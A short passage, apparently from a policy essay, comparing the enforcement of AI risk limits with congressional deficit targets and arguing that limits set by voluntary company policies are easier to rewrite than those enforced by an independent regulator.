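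The inferences about bad years and growing penalties are still useful as predictions of what governments and companies would do, although they rest on one country's experience with one law. They are less useful as advice, because Congress could respond to an unreachable target by accepting a larger deficit and more debt, whereas accepting a higher risk of catastrophe could lead to irreversible harm. The case for enforcing an AI limit is therefore stronger than the case for enforcing a deficit target, even when enforcement is very expensive.

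The inference about rewriting limits is strongest for voluntary company policies, where the company that a limit constrains can also change it. It is less certain for a law that an independent regulator enforces. For such a law, the record of nuclear or aviation regulators would be better evidence than Congress's attempts to limit itself.
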